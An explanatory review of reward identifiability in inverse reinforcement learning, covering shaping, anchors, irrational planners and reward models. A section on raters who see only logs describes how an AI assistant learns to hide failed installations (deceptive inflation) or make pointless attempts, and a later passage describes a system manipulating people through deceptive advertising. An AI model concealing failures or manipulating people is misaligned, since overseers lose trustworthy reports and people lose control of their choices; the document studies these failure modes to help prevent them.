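An analyst can separate immediate rewards from the value of the future by observing behaviour in which the two combine differently. Suppose a second agent has the same rewards but is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.5. If landing in B gives a reward of 1, this agent also goes to B 73% of the time, because its future prospects are the same from either state. If entering B gives a reward of 10 and leaving it carries a penalty of 10, the less patient agent gives less weight to the eventual penalty. Going to B then has an advantage of 5, compared with 1 for the first agent, and the second agent goes there 99.3% of the time. Observing the second agent would therefore distinguish the two reward functions, which no amount of data on the first agent could do.

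Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two agents that share a reward function but differ in their discount factors or in where their actions lead. The agents' behaviour together determines the reward, up to a constant added everywhere, if only constant changes to the reward are shaping changes in both situations. Cao and colleagues call such a pair of situations value-distinguishing. Further observations of this kind would not determine the constant, because it has no effect on behaviour.

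A pair of agents can satisfy the condition and still be of little practical use. If the second agent's discount factor were 0.89, the reward for entering and leaving would predict that it goes to B 75.0% of the time, against 73.1% for the original reward. Unlimited data would distinguish the two rewards, but with only a few hundred observations, sampling error would obscure the difference. The theorem also requires that both agents have the same reward function and that the analyst know both discount factors. It would be hard to find two people known to share the same tastes and to differ by a known amount in patience. Changing the environment of a single agent avoids this difficulty, if the change doesn't alter what the agent wants.

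A known deadline can also help separate immediate rewards from future value. At the last step, the agent's choice depends only on immediate rewards and any final payoff. If the two-state agent knows it has one move left and no final payoff, it goes to B 73% of the time under the first reward in the table and more than 99.99% under the second. Choices at earlier steps then show how the rewards in different states compare. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the whole run-up to a deadline identifies the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time, the final payoff is known, and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied paths.

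### Restrictions and conventions

Analysts who have only one agent in one environment usually narrow the class of reward functions by making assumptions. They often assume that the reward depends only on the state, not on the action. In the table, this leaves only the third of the four rows.

The data can contradict this restriction. In the two-state example, a reward for being in a state can affect a choice only by making one destination better than the other. The destinations are the same from A as from B, so the agent must go to B equally often from both. If it went there 73% of the time from A and 50% from B, no state-only reward would fit. But a good fit doesn't prove the assumption. The agent in the example does go to B equally often from both states, although its true reward is for landing in B and not for being there.

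Even when the reward does depend only on the state, behaviour may leave more than a constant undetermined. Suppose someone alternates strictly between days at work and evenings at home, and makes choices in both. Adding 1 to the reward of every daytime state and subtracting 1.11 from every evening state does not change the person's behaviour at $\gamma = 0.9$, because each day is followed by an evening and the two changes cancel. The analyst can rank the days and rank the evenings, but cannot compare days with evenings, because the person never chooses between them. Cao and colleagues give the condition that excludes such cases, which is roughly that a chain of shared predecessors must link all the states.

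Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies the state-only assumption to neural networks. It trains one network for the reward and another for the potential, in the hope that the second will capture whatever is specific to the training environment. Rawat and Rust describe a test on a simulated four-legged robot with two legs disabled. A policy trained only to imitate the demonstrations failed completely, while the learned reward let the robot develop a new crawling gait. Kang shows that the separation is guaranteed only if the reward depends solely on the state, actions have deterministic outcomes, the states are suitably linked, and training reaches its exact optimum; if any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

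Economists more often choose one action in each state, called an anchor action, and fix its reward in advance, usually at zero. This supplies the $n$ missing numbers, and the rest of the reward follows from the policy. If the analyst of the two-state agent assumes that going to A has zero reward, the calculation returns the first row of the table, which is the true reward. But assuming that staying put has zero reward seems at least as natural, and that returns the second row, with its reward of 10 for entering B and penalty of 10 for leaving.

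Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can fit. Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous" because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards and possibly wrong predictions. These judgements are compatible because, whichever anchor is chosen, every policy has a reward that fits it, so even a perfect fit can't show whether the anchor is right.

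An anchor is informative only if something outside the behavioural data supports it. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) generalise the anchor to a known average reward in each state, which an analyst might estimate from a separate dataset that records rewards. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction that used quitting as the anchor, setting its immediate and future payoffs to zero. This is a sensible baseline, but readers who quit spend their time on something else. The estimated enjoyment of a chapter is therefore relative to that alternative, and would change if the alternative did.

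### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

An analyst doesn't always need to choose among the rewards that fit. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a test for this. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward function $R$ would produce and $g(R)$ the thing the analyst wants to compute from it. The ambiguity does no harm if

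$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

Any two rewards that can't be distinguished using the data must give the same answer to the analyst's question. If the question is which policy is best in the environment where the data came from, potential shaping meets this requirement because it leaves the best policies unchanged.

Behaviour also determines how much better one policy is than another. Shaping changes the total discounted reward of every plan from a given starting state by the same amount, $-\Phi$ of that state, because the terms for later states cancel. Starting from B in the example, going to B forever earns 10 under the first reward in the table and 0 under the second, while going to A forever earns 0 and −10. Going to B is therefore better by 10 under both rewards. van der Laan and colleagues use this to estimate the difference between two policies, with $\log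 \pi$ in place of the unknown reward. They can also predict what the agent would do if someone removed one of its options, and how much it would gain or lose compared with its present behaviour. These comparisons and predictions hold only if the discount factor and transition probabilities stay the same.

Much practical work stays close to these conditions. Rawat and Rust cite a study that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Most of the roads recommended next month will already be in last month's data, so there is little need to know which reward in the class is the true one. Whether a recovered reward is adequate therefore depends on its use. Skalse and Abate (2024) make the same distinction in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Any reward that helps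 is good enough for imitating an agent, but the reward has to be faithful if the aim is to find out what the agent wants.

### When the environment changes

Economists often want to predict behaviour under conditions that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which had taxed new cars so heavily for so long that the records contained little evidence of what people would do under a lower tax. Economists estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the old tax, then computed what would happen under other tax rates. Such a forecast is safe only if every reward function that fits the old behaviour predicts the same behaviour under the new conditions, or if there is independent evidence for one of them.

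Reward functions that predict the same behaviour may disagree when actions start to lead somewhere else. Suppose the way from A to B in the example is blocked, so that an agent in A stays there whichever action it picks. If an analyst has recorded the second row's rewards as a table of states and actions, the table still gives "go to B" a reward of 10 in state A. It therefore predicts that the agent will choose this useless action more than 99.99% of the time. A table made from the first row predicts 73%, although the two tables made identical predictions before the way was blocked.

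The result is different if the analyst records the reward for each move the agent actually makes. "Entering B gives a reward of 10" and "landing in B gives a reward of 1" both give nothing to an agent that stays in A, so both predict that it will pick each action half the time. In general, if the reward depends on the state the agent ends up in, shaping cancels out under any transition probabilities, as long as the discount factor stays the same. The tables failed because their shaping term was an average over the states the actions used to lead to.

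Letting the reward depend on the outcome introduces another ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability, and the agent receives 1 either way. A reward of 100 for ending up in B and −98 for ending up in A has the same average. Only the average enters $Q$, so the agent would behave identically. If a new environment raises the chance of reaching B to 60%, the average reward stays at 1 under the first description but rises to 20.8 under the second. Skalse and colleagues call changing the rewards in this way $S'$-redistribution. They prove that, for any choice of expected rewards for the actions whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and produces those expected rewards in the new environment. The data therefore place essentially no constraint on the agent's rewards there.

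This extreme result depends on allowing a separate reward for every combination of state, action and outcome. If the analyst can assume that reaching B is worth the same however the agent got there, the reward can vary much less. If the reward depends only on the state and action, shaping is the only freedom left, but the failure with the blocked path can then occur. Neither form of reward is safe to use in a new environment without further evidence. Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments, since most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar ambiguities. Their analysis also covers pairwise preference data, where the details differ somewhat.

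Some predictions still hold when the environment changes because all the rewards in the class happen to imply them. With the path blocked, for instance, the two tables give different predictions of what the agent does in A, but any table that also lists the same reward for both actions there would predict an even split. An analyst can check whether the rewards imply the same prediction by computing it under several shaped versions of the reward, including some with large potentials. If the results differ, the prediction depends on the choice of reward and not only on the behaviour.

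### Reporting every reward that fits

Researchers can report every reward compatible with the data, called the feasible reward set, instead of choosing one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for several imperfect demonstrators without assuming a formula for how people make mistakes. Each demonstrator has a declared limit on how far they fall short of the best possible performance, and a reward stays in the set if every demonstrator is within their limit under that reward. Each limit can be written as linear inequalities, so a computer can search the set efficiently.

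In the two-state example, consider only rewards that give $b$ for landing in B and zero for landing in A. A demonstrator goes to B 73% of the time, and we are told that this loses at most 0.3 reward per step compared with always making the better choice. If $b$ is positive, the demonstrator misses out on it in 27% of steps, so $b$ can be at most about 1.12. If $b$ is negative, going to B is the mistake, so $b$ must be at least about −0.41. A second demonstrator goes to B 95% of the time and loses at most 0.1 per step, which raises the lower limit to about −0.11 but doesn't change the upper one. The remaining range includes the true value, 1, along with many other values.

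Adding demonstrators never enlarges the feasible set, and Kim and colleagues show exactly when a new one shrinks it. A nearly optimal demonstrator helps, but so can a group of poor ones if their failings differ enough to rule out the wrong rewards. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which two standard methods that pick a single best-fitting reward stay wrong by a fixed amount, while the feasible set comes as close to the right one as desired. One reason is that likelihood-based methods tend to assign high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, including their mistakes.

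The set always contains some useless reward functions. If the reward is the same everywhere, as when $b = 0$, all behaviour is optimal and every demonstrator is within their limit. A researcher who wants to train a system therefore has to choose from the set by some further criterion, and that choice is again partly a convention. The set also depends on the declared limits. If someone had declared that the first demonstrator's mistakes reduced the reward by at most 0.2 per step, $b$ could be at most about 0.74, and the method would have excluded the true reward.

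## Recovering goals when an agent's rationality or beliefs are unknown

Someone at a party eats a second slice of cake, groans, and says it was a mistake. They may have meant to stop at one slice and given in, or wanted the cake and complained out of politeness. An analyst who knew how good this person is at doing what they want could tell these cases apart. But learning that requires comparing what the person does with what they want, and nobody has a record of what they want.

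*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) isolates this problem by assuming the analyst already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, including situations that never arise. Further observation would therefore add nothing, and the only task left is to explain the behaviour.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

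A planner is the procedure, rational or not, that turns an agent's reward function into behaviour. It contains all of the agent's skill, bias and clumsiness. If $p$ is the planner, $R$ the reward function and $\pi$ the observed policy, an explanation of the behaviour is any pair $(p, R)$ with

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Every reward function belongs to some such pair. To see this, pick any $R$ at all, and let $p$ be the planner that ignores whatever reward it receives and always returns $\pi$. That is the whole proof. An analyst who prefers probabilities runs into the same trouble in the likelihood of a reward function,

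$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p),$$

because the sum has no value until somebody supplies $P(p)$, the probability that people plan in each possible way.

This is worse than the ambiguity from potential shaping. An analyst can reduce that ambiguity by watching the agent in other environments, but that doesn't help here because $\pi$ already covers every situation the agent could face.

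This ambiguity is also a problem for anyone who wants to help the person. The regret of a plan is how much less reward it earns than the best plan would have. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, which implies that whatever plan a helper follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. An example shows why this holds if rewards can be positive or negative. Suppose $R$ is the reward function with the largest gap between the best and worst plans, which earn 10 and 0. A helper's plan that earns 4 has a regret of 6. If the person's true reward is $-R$, the best plan earns 0 and the helper's earns −4, a regret of 4. The two regrets add up to 10 for any plan, so at least one of them is 5 or more. With no assumptions about the planner, the analyst can't rule out either reward.

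### Explanations that always fit

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that fit any behaviour whatsoever. They call them degenerate:

- The indifferent planner always returns $\pi$, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

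Any explanation of the behaviour also has an opposite that fits equally well. Reversing the sign of the reward, and changing the planner so that it first reverses the sign of its input, leaves the behaviour the same because the two reversals cancel.

The table applies all of these to the cake. Each row predicts the second slice, the groan and the remark.

| Explanation | What it implies about the person | What a helper should do |
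|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | They want nothing, and eating and groaning are just things they do | Anything, since nothing matters |
| Greedy planner, reward for what they did | They wanted the slice, and then they wanted to say it was a mistake | Leave them alone |
| Anti-greedy planner, penalty for what they did | They hated the slice and hated complaining about it, and always choose the worst option | Stop whatever they are about to do |
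| Weak-willed planner, reward for health and some for cake | They wanted to stop at one slice and gave in | Put the cake away |
| The weak-willed explanation with both signs reversed | They want to be unwell and usually fail, and the second slice was a rare success | Bring more cake |

Most people would choose the fourth row without hesitation, but its advantage can't come from fitting the behaviour better.

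### Why simplicity doesn't pick the sensible explanation

Scientists often have infinitely many hypotheses that fit their data, and Occam's razor, the preference for simpler ones, is usually enough to choose among them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity ($K$), the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Their argument has three steps.

1. Anyone who has a program for a compatible pair can get the policy by running the planner on the reward. This takes only a little more code, say $c$ bits, so $K(\pi) \le K(p,R) + c$.
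2. Anyone who has a program for the policy can build a degenerate pair by adding a little code around it. The greedy pair, for instance, needs a rule that picks the largest number from a list and a check of whether an action is the one $\pi$ would take. So a degenerate pair has complexity of at most $K(\pi) + c$.
3. Putting these together, a degenerate pair is at most $2c$ bits longer than the shortest compatible pair of any kind.

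The sensible pair, they argue, is much longer because it has to specify how far every action falls short of what the person really wants. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of the planner would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because under two of them the person never makes a mistake, and under the third every action is equally mistaken.

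A simplicity prior typically halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. Suppose $c$ is 50 bits and the sensible pair needs 1,000 bits beyond the policy to describe the person's mistakes. The prior then makes a degenerate pair at least $2^{950}$ times as probable as the sensible one, and no data will change that ratio.

Other measures of simplicity do little better. Some priors also penalise slow programs, but the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair has nearly all its complexity in one of the two. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would still allow an explanation that uses the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the rest. An analyst can ban any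 particular absurdity with a couple of bits, but banning all of them would mean specifying most of the sensible explanation by hand.

### Objections to the argument

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and restrict their result to languages they call reasonable, in which the few operations they rely on, such as reversing a sign or picking a maximum, have short programs. "Reasonable" has no agreed definition, but designing a special language is still a weak way around their result, because the designer must already know the sensible pair.

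A more serious objection is that the sensible pair may not be much longer than the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, but their evidence mostly shows that the sensible pair is complicated, and the policy is complicated too. Human behaviour comes from brains that do seem to contain wants and ways of pursuing them, so the shortest program for everything a person would do might work by representing those wants and computing actions from them. If so, the sensible pair could be the shortest of all, and the degenerate pairs, which need extra code, would be up to 100 bits longer in the example above. Even that small difference would make a strict simplicity prior favour the sensible pair by as much as $2^{100}$ to one.

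The sensible pair has to specify both the behaviour and which parts of it are mistakes, while the policy specifies only the behaviour. The pair must therefore be longer than the policy unless some short program can derive the mistakes from the behaviour. Philosophers and economists have long looked for such a program, and nobody has found one. People don't even agree on what the mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which American and Indian participants explained the same acts in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about which choices in a gambling puzzle were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The conjecture is therefore plausible but unproved.

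Critics have also said that the argument would refute Occam's razor everywhere. Physicists divide the world into laws and starting conditions, yet they avoid silly divisions such as a single "law" that lists every event in history. But physicists can judge a law by how well it predicts what would happen under other conditions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the policy already includes what the person would do under all conditions, so someone could predict everything the cake-eater would do and still not know whether to put the cake away.

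The reversed explanation is the hardest to reject for being longer. Adding two changes that cancel usually makes a theory longer, so physicists don't worry about such theories. Here it isn't clear which version has the additions. Engineers write the same optimiser sometimes as maximising a reward and sometimes as minimising a loss, and neither program is noticeably longer. Deciding whether the person seeks or avoids the quantity in the program takes about one bit of information, which we can't get by preferring the simpler explanation.

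### Assuming a planner that is slightly wrong

In practice researchers assume a planner, usually some form of noisy optimality, and solve for the reward. Real people don't follow these formulas, so what matters is how much error a wrong planner causes. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which mistakes do no harm. In their setup the analyst assumes a planner $f$, the person really uses $g$, and with unlimited data the analyst ends up with a reward $R_h$ that satisfies

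$$f(R_h) = g(R^*),$$

where $R^*$ is the person's true reward. They ask whether $R_h$ has the same best policies as $R^*$ and, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

How wrong an analyst can be about the way a person chooses actions, and still recover the person's goals, depends on the planner the analyst assumes. A common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. An analyst who assumes this will recover a reward with the right best policies exactly when the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. To get the whole ranking of policies right, the analyst can be wrong only about the noise level. The same holds for the standard planner for noisily optimal agents, in which agents allow for their own future noise. An analyst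 who assumes perfect optimality has no room for error about how the person chooses actions.

The condition on best actions separates noise from bias. If the cake-eater declines a second slice on most evenings and slips now and then, an analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality will still conclude that they prefer to decline. If they give in on 60% of evenings, the analyst will conclude that they prefer to eat it, and observing more evenings will strengthen that conclusion. Researchers have built planners that model some known human biases, including discounting the near future too steeply and avoiding risk. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong planner caused large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate planner reduced them.

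The analyst also has to know the discount factor and where each action leads. In the two-state example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gets a reward of 1 for landing in B and goes there 73% of the time. Suppose the analyst believes the discount factor is 0.89. Any potential shaping with 0.89 then seems harmless, including a potential of 200 for B and 0 for A. This gives a reward of 179 for entering B, −21 for staying there, −200 for leaving and 0 for staying in A. With a discount factor of 0.89, these rewards fit the behaviour perfectly. But shaping with the wrong factor leaves something behind:

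$$0.89\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[0.9\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] - 0.01\,\Phi(s').$$

The bracket has no effect on an agent whose discount factor is 0.9, but the last term subtracts 2 from the reward for landing in B. The agent effectively loses 1 each time it lands there, so it would go there only 27% of the time. A helper who used the inferred reward with the correct discount factor would steer the agent away from the state it likes.

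*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that small errors in the assumptions about an agent can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. The paper compares two rewards by removing the parts that never affect how policies rank and scaling what remains to the same size. A distance of 0 means the rewards rank policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite order. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, no standard model of the agent's planning guarantees that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one. The same is true if the assumption about where actions lead is wrong. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so an analyst can't expect to know the exact figure.

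They also prove that two policies can be arbitrarily close while the rewards behind them are almost exact opposites. In the simplest cases, confusing the two rewards matters little to the agent. If landing in B is worth 0.02 to the agent, it goes there 50.5% of the time, and if landing there is worth −0.02, it goes there 49.5% of the time. These rewards are opposites once they are scaled to the same size, so mistaking one for the other is a large error by this measure, even though the agent hardly cares where it lands in either case.

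All of these are worst-case results over every possible reward function. A potential of 200 in a world where the real stakes are around 1 looks contrived, and a prior against such rewards would exclude it. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards can remove the counterexamples. For example, if only one transition carries any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best, so getting it wrong does no harm. But the restricted set must still contain the true reward, which can't be confirmed from behaviour.

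### Raters who see only part of what happened

A person can also choose badly because they are wrong about the facts. This matters for people who rate AI systems, since a system that runs commands or browses the web does much of its work out of sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who see an observation $o$, such as a log file, and form beliefs about what really happened. The rater then compares two observations by the total reward they expect each to represent:

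$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\Big(\beta\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid o] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid o']\big)\Big).$$

Here $G$ is the total reward of a sequence of events, $\beta$ sets how consistent the rater is, and the rater's beliefs determine the averages. Ordinary training from comparisons ignores this averaging and treats the rater's judgment of the log as a judgment of the events.

In the main example, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers and then may try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the graphics card for general computation. Installing the drivers earns a reward of 1, and installing CUDA successfully adds 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, or 6 if the assistant also suppresses the error message. If attempts succeed half the time, the average total reward for trying is 3.5 when the assistant leaves errors visible and 3 when it suppresses them.

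The rater sees only the log. If it reports the drivers and doesn't mention CUDA, the assistant may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or it may have hidden a failure, for a total of −5. A rater who thinks these equally likely values the log at −2. An openly reported failure totals −4, so hiding it looks better. In the rater's eyes, trying with errors suppressed is worth 4.5 on average and trying openly is worth 3.5, and training will teach the assistant to hide its failures. If $r$ is the extra penalty for hiding, this happens whenever the rater's suspicion of a hidden failure is below

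$$\frac{5}{5+r},$$

which is 83% in this case. A rater can be quite suspicious and still reward concealment.

A more suspicious rater causes a different problem. Suppose an attempt succeeds only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after installing the drivers, and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping is worth 1, but the rater values it at −4.4. The rater correctly values an open attempt at −2.5. Training therefore teaches the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and the concealment in the previous case deceptive inflation. They prove that if the events fully determine the log and training on such comparisons replaces an optimal policy with a worse one, the new policy must show at least one of these faults.

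If an analyst knew exactly what the rater believes after seeing each log, they could replace the ordinary formula with the one above. With unlimited comparisons, they could then determine $G$ up to a constant and a remaining ambiguity. This ambiguity consists of the changes to $G$ that average to zero under the rater's beliefs for every log and that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce.

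The CUDA example still contains such a change. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose a rater who sees that log thinks the two cases are equally likely. The comparisons then determine only the average value of the two kinds of success, which is 10. Values of 110 for success with errors suppressed and −90 for success without would fit the comparisons just as well, and a system that learned them would suppress errors every time.

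In a similar example, the ambiguity disappears. The assistant installs Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so a log that mentions only Python could mean that the assistant stopped or that NumPy installed silently. But the analyst can calculate the total reward for installing Python and stopping from unambiguous logs. It equals the total for a failed NumPy installation after Python, minus the total for a failure at the very start, plus the total for doing nothing, because the rewards for the individual states cancel to leave that total. The analyst can then use the rater's verdict on the unclear log to work out the value of the silent success.

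Lang and colleagues tested the corrected method with simulated raters in four settings, two for each example. Ordinary training did not find the best policy in any of them, while the corrected method found it in three. The corrected method failed in the fourth, a CUDA setting, because of the remaining ambiguity. Lang and colleagues attribute its success in the other CUDA setting to luck, since the theory predicts the same ambiguity there.

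They also prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in $G$. This is more encouraging than the results on discount factors, but the bound on the error in $G$ includes a factor that can be large when the logs provide little evidence for the distinctions the analyst needs to make.

### Modelling what raters believe

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a model in which raters think in features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. This is more realistic than assuming that raters assign a probability to every possible sequence of events, since nobody could write those probabilities down and raters surely don't compute them. In a well-known case, raters watching a video gave good marks to a simulated hand that was only in front of the ball. If the analyst knows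 that they believed the hand had grasped it, the feedback is still useful, because it shows that they value grasping.

Suppose that the rater assigns a value $R(\omega)$ to each feature $\omega$. An event sequence $\xi$ really contains the feature to the extent $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$, and on seeing an observation $o$, the rater believes that it is present to the extent $\epsilon_\omega(o)$. The true value and the rater's verdict are then

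$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R(\omega), \qquad G_O(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R(\omega).$$

The analyst has to know the rater's beliefs, and those beliefs have to vary enough, but they don't have to be accurate. Suppose the features are "the tests pass" and "the program deleted files". A rater gives a log 3 when they conclude that the tests pass and nothing was deleted, and gives another −2 when they conclude that the tests pass and files were deleted. Deleting files is therefore worth −5 to the rater, even if they were mistaken about both logs. If no log ever makes this rater suspect a deletion, their feedback can't show how much they would mind one. The ambiguity vanishes if the true features of every event sequence are a weighted sum of the features that raters believe they see. Without prior restrictions on the values $R(\omega)$, this condition is also necessary.

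The beliefs are hidden, though, and a good fit can't validate a model of them. Lang and Forré point out that a trivial model with the single feature "goodness" always fits. In this model, the goodness of each event sequence is its true value, and the goodness of each observation is the rater's verdict, so specifying the model requires already knowing the true values. This is much like the greedy planner, whose reward is just a copy of the behaviour.

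Lang and Forré don't expect anybody to list a rater's features exactly. They prove that a richer set is enough if a linear map can translate it into the rater's own features in a way that agrees with the rater's beliefs about each observation, and if the richer model leaves no ambiguity. They suggest taking the features from the internal states of a large pretrained model, but they haven't tried it. A longer list of features is more likely to include what the rater has in mind, but it needs more varied feedback to determine all the values.

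### Assumptions that observation can't supply

People routinely judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Because their theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as a goal or a mistake, and hope that a few simple ones will be enough when combined with data.

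One candidate assumption is that when people sincerely say an action was a mistake, it usually was one by their own standards, and that most actions they don't regret were not mistakes. This eliminates four of the five explanations of the cake. The indifferent and greedy planners never make mistakes, so they leave the person nothing to regret. Under the anti-greedy planner, every action is a mistake, including those the person is happy with. Under the reversed explanation, the second slice was a success. Only the weak-willed person remains, so the assumption determines the sign of the reward, which simplicity could not do.

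The assumption has obvious exceptions. Someone who loses a sensible bet may regret it only because they lost, and someone with an eating disorder may regret every meal. An analyst can add conditions for such cases, but each condition is another judgement about what counts as a mistake, and the analyst can explain the person's behaviour equally well without it. In this sense, normative assumptions help define a person's values as well as estimate them.

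Another approach is to learn a person's biases from tasks where their goal is known. Suppose someone will get a bonus for finishing a report by Friday, and always starts on Thursday night. If the analyst assumes they want the bonus, their behaviour reveals something about how they plan. When the same person keeps putting off learning Spanish, the analyst can attribute the delay to procrastination and infer that they want to learn it. Rohin Shah and colleagues studied this approach in 2019, learning the planner and the reward in separate steps. Skalse and Abate report that Shah's team found significant practical difficulties. A related method starts with a noisily rational planner and lets it adapt to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. Armstrong and Mindermann call this method a promising first try.

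Both methods also depend on normative assumptions. The first requires that the person really has the stated goal and has the same biases elsewhere. A parent told to win a chess game may prefer to let their child win, and an analyst who takes the instruction at face value will conclude that the parent is bad at chess. The second requires that people are close to rational, which limits how far the planner can move from its starting point.

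These assumptions matter most when a system can change the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that can manipulate a person into pursuing a new goal, for example with deceptive advertising. If the person then buys the product, they may be rational and want different things in different situations, in which case the manipulation did no harm. Or they may have wanted the same things all along, and the advertisement overrode their judgement. Both accounts fit the person's behaviour, and the second seems right. But the second is also dangerous, because a system that believes people often fail to get what they want may conclude that it should make their decisions for them.

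### Looking inside the agent

Evidence about an agent's goals may also come from sources other than behaviour. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a hand of poker in which Alice, who holds a full house, must call Bob's bet or fold. Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is improbable given the cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be in love with Bob, have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens, and want to flatter him by letting him win. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

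If Alice were a computer program, an analyst could read her code to tell whether she wants money or wants Bob, even though both versions of her made the same move. The version that wants money estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The version that wants Bob estimates that chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below 50%.

That conclusion depends on how the variables in the code are labelled. Suppose the analyst finds a program that computes a number $x$ from Bob's behaviour and calls if $x$ is below 0.5. Alice is trying to lose if $x$ is the probability that she wins, but trying to win if $x$ is the probability that Bob wins. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and the variables in a brain have no labels.

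Armstrong later distinguished three kinds of access an analyst might have to an agent. With black-box access, the analyst knows only what the agent does in each situation, which is what Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes. White-box access adds the agent's internal workings, such as every line of code or every connection between neurons, but without labels. With structured white-box access, the analyst also knows what the parts do, such as which represent beliefs about the world and which evaluate outcomes. In blog posts, Armstrong proposed looking for human preferences in the models people use when they think about a choice. Before taking the second slice, the cake-eater may have pictured feeling ill later and judged that outcome to be worse. That judgement is part of how the person decided, even if they ate the cake anyway.

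An analyst who could find such judgements would have evidence that behaviour can't provide. The indifferent planner would misdescribe the mechanism, since the person did compare outcomes before acting. But the analyst would first have to establish what the internal variables stand for. In the poker program, the analyst could record $x$ over thousands of hands and see whether it tends to be high when Alice wins or when Bob does. This is good evidence if Alice's estimates are roughly accurate. That is an assumption about her rationality, but a much weaker one than assuming that she plays well.

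Even with correct labels, an analyst must still choose which internal states count as the person's goals. The cake-eater's brain may contain both a craving for the second slice and a plan to avoid it, and both influence behaviour. Treating the plan as what the person wants and the craving as interference is a normative assumption, and a full map of the brain would be equally consistent with the opposite one.

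## Recovering hidden factors from a reward model trained on preferences

An analyst can run a reward model on any response and read the score. It is harder to say what the score measures, because developers fit the model to choices that many people made for different reasons, and they usually don't include who made each choice in the model's input.

### Scores for different prompts

A chatbot's reward model scores a response $y$ to a particular prompt $x$, so the Bradley–Terry model becomes

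$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big).$$

Both responses answer the same prompt. Adding a constant $c(x)$ to every score for that prompt therefore changes nothing:

$$\big[r(x,y) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y') + c(x)\big] = r(x,y) - r(x,y').$$

Suppose a reward model gives 7 to an answer about tax and 3 to a poem. Adding 10 to every score for the poem's prompt raises the poem to 13 but doesn't change any predicted choice between answers to the same prompt. Comparisons of such answers therefore provide no evidence about whether the tax answer is better than the poem. An analyst who averages scores by topic to find a chatbot's weaknesses may be averaging arbitrary constants that depend on how the network happened to generalise from one prompt to another.

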